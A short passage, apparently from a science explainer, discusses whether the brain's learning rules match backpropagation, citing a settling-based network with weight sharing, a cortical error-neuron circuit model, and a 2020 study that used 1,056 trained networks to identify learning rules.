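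We learn more from a proposed rule that does well, even if the brain doesn't use it. Kerjan and colleagues' network shows that learning by settling needn't reduce accuracy much, at least with weight sharing, so we can't assume that the brain learns much less well because it lacks backpropagation's separate error signals. Researchers could learn more about the remaining loss of accuracy by repeating the test on ImageNet without weight sharing.

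Researchers would have to identify the brain's learning rule before they could measure how much biological constraints reduce its efficiency. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* proposes a circuit that learns continuously, without separate phases, and describes measurements that could distinguish it from rival models. *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020) describes how researchers used 1,056 artificial networks, trained with known rules, to find out which kinds of measurement reveal the rule. To identify the rule in living animals, researchers will probably need to record neurons with more precise timing during learning. If they succeed, engineers could test the brain's rule against backpropagation.
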